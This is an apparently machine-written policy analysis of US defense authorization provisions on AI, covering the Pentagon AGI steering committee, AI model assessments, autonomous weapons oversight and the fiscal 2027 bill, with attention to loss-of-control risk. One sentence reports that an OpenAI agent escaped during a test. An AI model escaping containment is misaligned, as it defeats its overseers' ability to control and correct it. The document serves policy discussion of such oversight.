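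The last duty comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything else in the three provisions. It could lead a general to ask whether people could override an AI system, which is part of what Jill Tokuda asked at the June 2025 hearing on China. But the section doesn't use the term "loss of control" or mention extinction, and the committee has to propose guardrails for human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The section also doesn't define AGI, so the committee can choose a definition under which AGI is already close or one under which it is decades away.

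It is also hard to connect section 1535 to any one member's warning. House and Senate negotiators included it in the compromise text they unveiled on December 7, 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). After the provision passed, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Banks suggested that the committee focus on competition with China, which is a different concern from an AI that nobody can override.

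Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could push the Pentagon to plan for AGI but might easily become a formality. It has no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due, and busy members may send subordinates. As of June 30, 2026, no public information showed whether it had been set up on time or had met. The law doesn't require the department to announce either event, so the lack of information doesn't prove that the department missed the deadline.

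The department's own priorities are a further reason for doubt. In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His deputy now leads the committee that has to plan for those risks. The committee's findings will at least get some outside scrutiny, because the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee closes on December 31, 2027.

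### Rules for the military's own AI

Other sections of recent defense acts cover the AI that the Pentagon buys and uses. In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress told a Pentagon council to assess AI models for national security risks and recommend legislation, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires a team to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

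Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and that the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. The most powerful models may have only a few users. OpenAI's agent escaped during a test, and the team wouldn't have to assess a system that did the same in a military laboratory.

Section 1513 comes closest to binding AI developers. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI that guard against insider threats, tampering and corrupted training data. Lawfare notes that these standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts, but companies that don't sell to the Pentagon can ignore them. The standards are also meant to protect models from attackers rather than to contain the models themselves.

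Congress has been more persistent about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a person decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. In the act for fiscal 2024, Congress required a briefing whenever the department changes the directive. A year later it required annual reports on the weapons the department approves, and in the fiscal 2026 act it required notice within 30 days of any waiver. These provisions give members more information but leave the decision to the Pentagon.

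### Why the defense act carried them

Members could attach these provisions to the defense act because it covers many subjects and reliably passes. The fiscal 2026 act ran to almost 3,100 pages and authorized $900.6 billion, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records that the House agreed to the act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20. A member who disliked section 1535 could have voted against it only by voting against the whole act.

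A stand-alone bill needs either scarce time on the Senate floor or the consent of every senator. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana sought that consent for his AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026. The Senate blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Negotiators dropped an attempt to override state AI laws shortly before the fiscal 2026 defense act passed, because a dispute of that kind can endanger the whole bill. The three provisions survived partly because they only required officials to write reports, take part in a committee and follow a principle that the military already accepted. AI companies had little reason to oppose them. A licensing system or a shutdown order would have met opposition from industry and from the committees that normally handle commerce.

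Congress has used defense bills for stronger measures when enough members agreed. Basumallik and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar program, which began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill and helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction. The fiscal 2019 defense act effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The AI provisions are therefore weak partly because members did not agree on stronger ones, and partly because of the limits of the defense act.

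### The bill for fiscal 2027

The next defense bill has had more trouble passing. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on June 15, 2026 (U.S. Senate, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In July, the House passed its own by 216 to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*), and Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The full Senate still had not passed a bill by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

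The AI provisions in the two versions of the defense bill are mainly about weapons and the Pentagon's own systems. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Mark Kelly added one in June to ensure that people keep authority over the use of lethal force. His amendment addressed a specific danger, though he named none when he told Washington to "wake up" in September.

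The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require it to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate committee's draft would write far more of the policy into law. Both would keep a human answerable for a weapon, which matters if the weapon does something its operators did not intend, but neither covers AGI or a system that escapes its developers. The drafts also include reporting of AI incidents within the Pentagon, which could produce useful evidence about loss of control, though not from private laboratories.

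Some senators wanted to use the defense bill to create an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that the effort had taken on new significance in the debate over AI safety. Antitrust law can punish competitors for agreeing to hold back a product, so an exemption might let AI companies agree to slow down together, though it would not require them to.

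In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final act. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. In 2025, negotiators published their compromise on December 7 and President Trump signed it 11 days later, so a similar timetable would put this year's final votes in the middle of the lame-duck session. If Congress misses the January 3 deadline, the bill and its fiscal 2027 provisions will lapse, but the Pentagon must still send Congress its report on AGI four weeks later.
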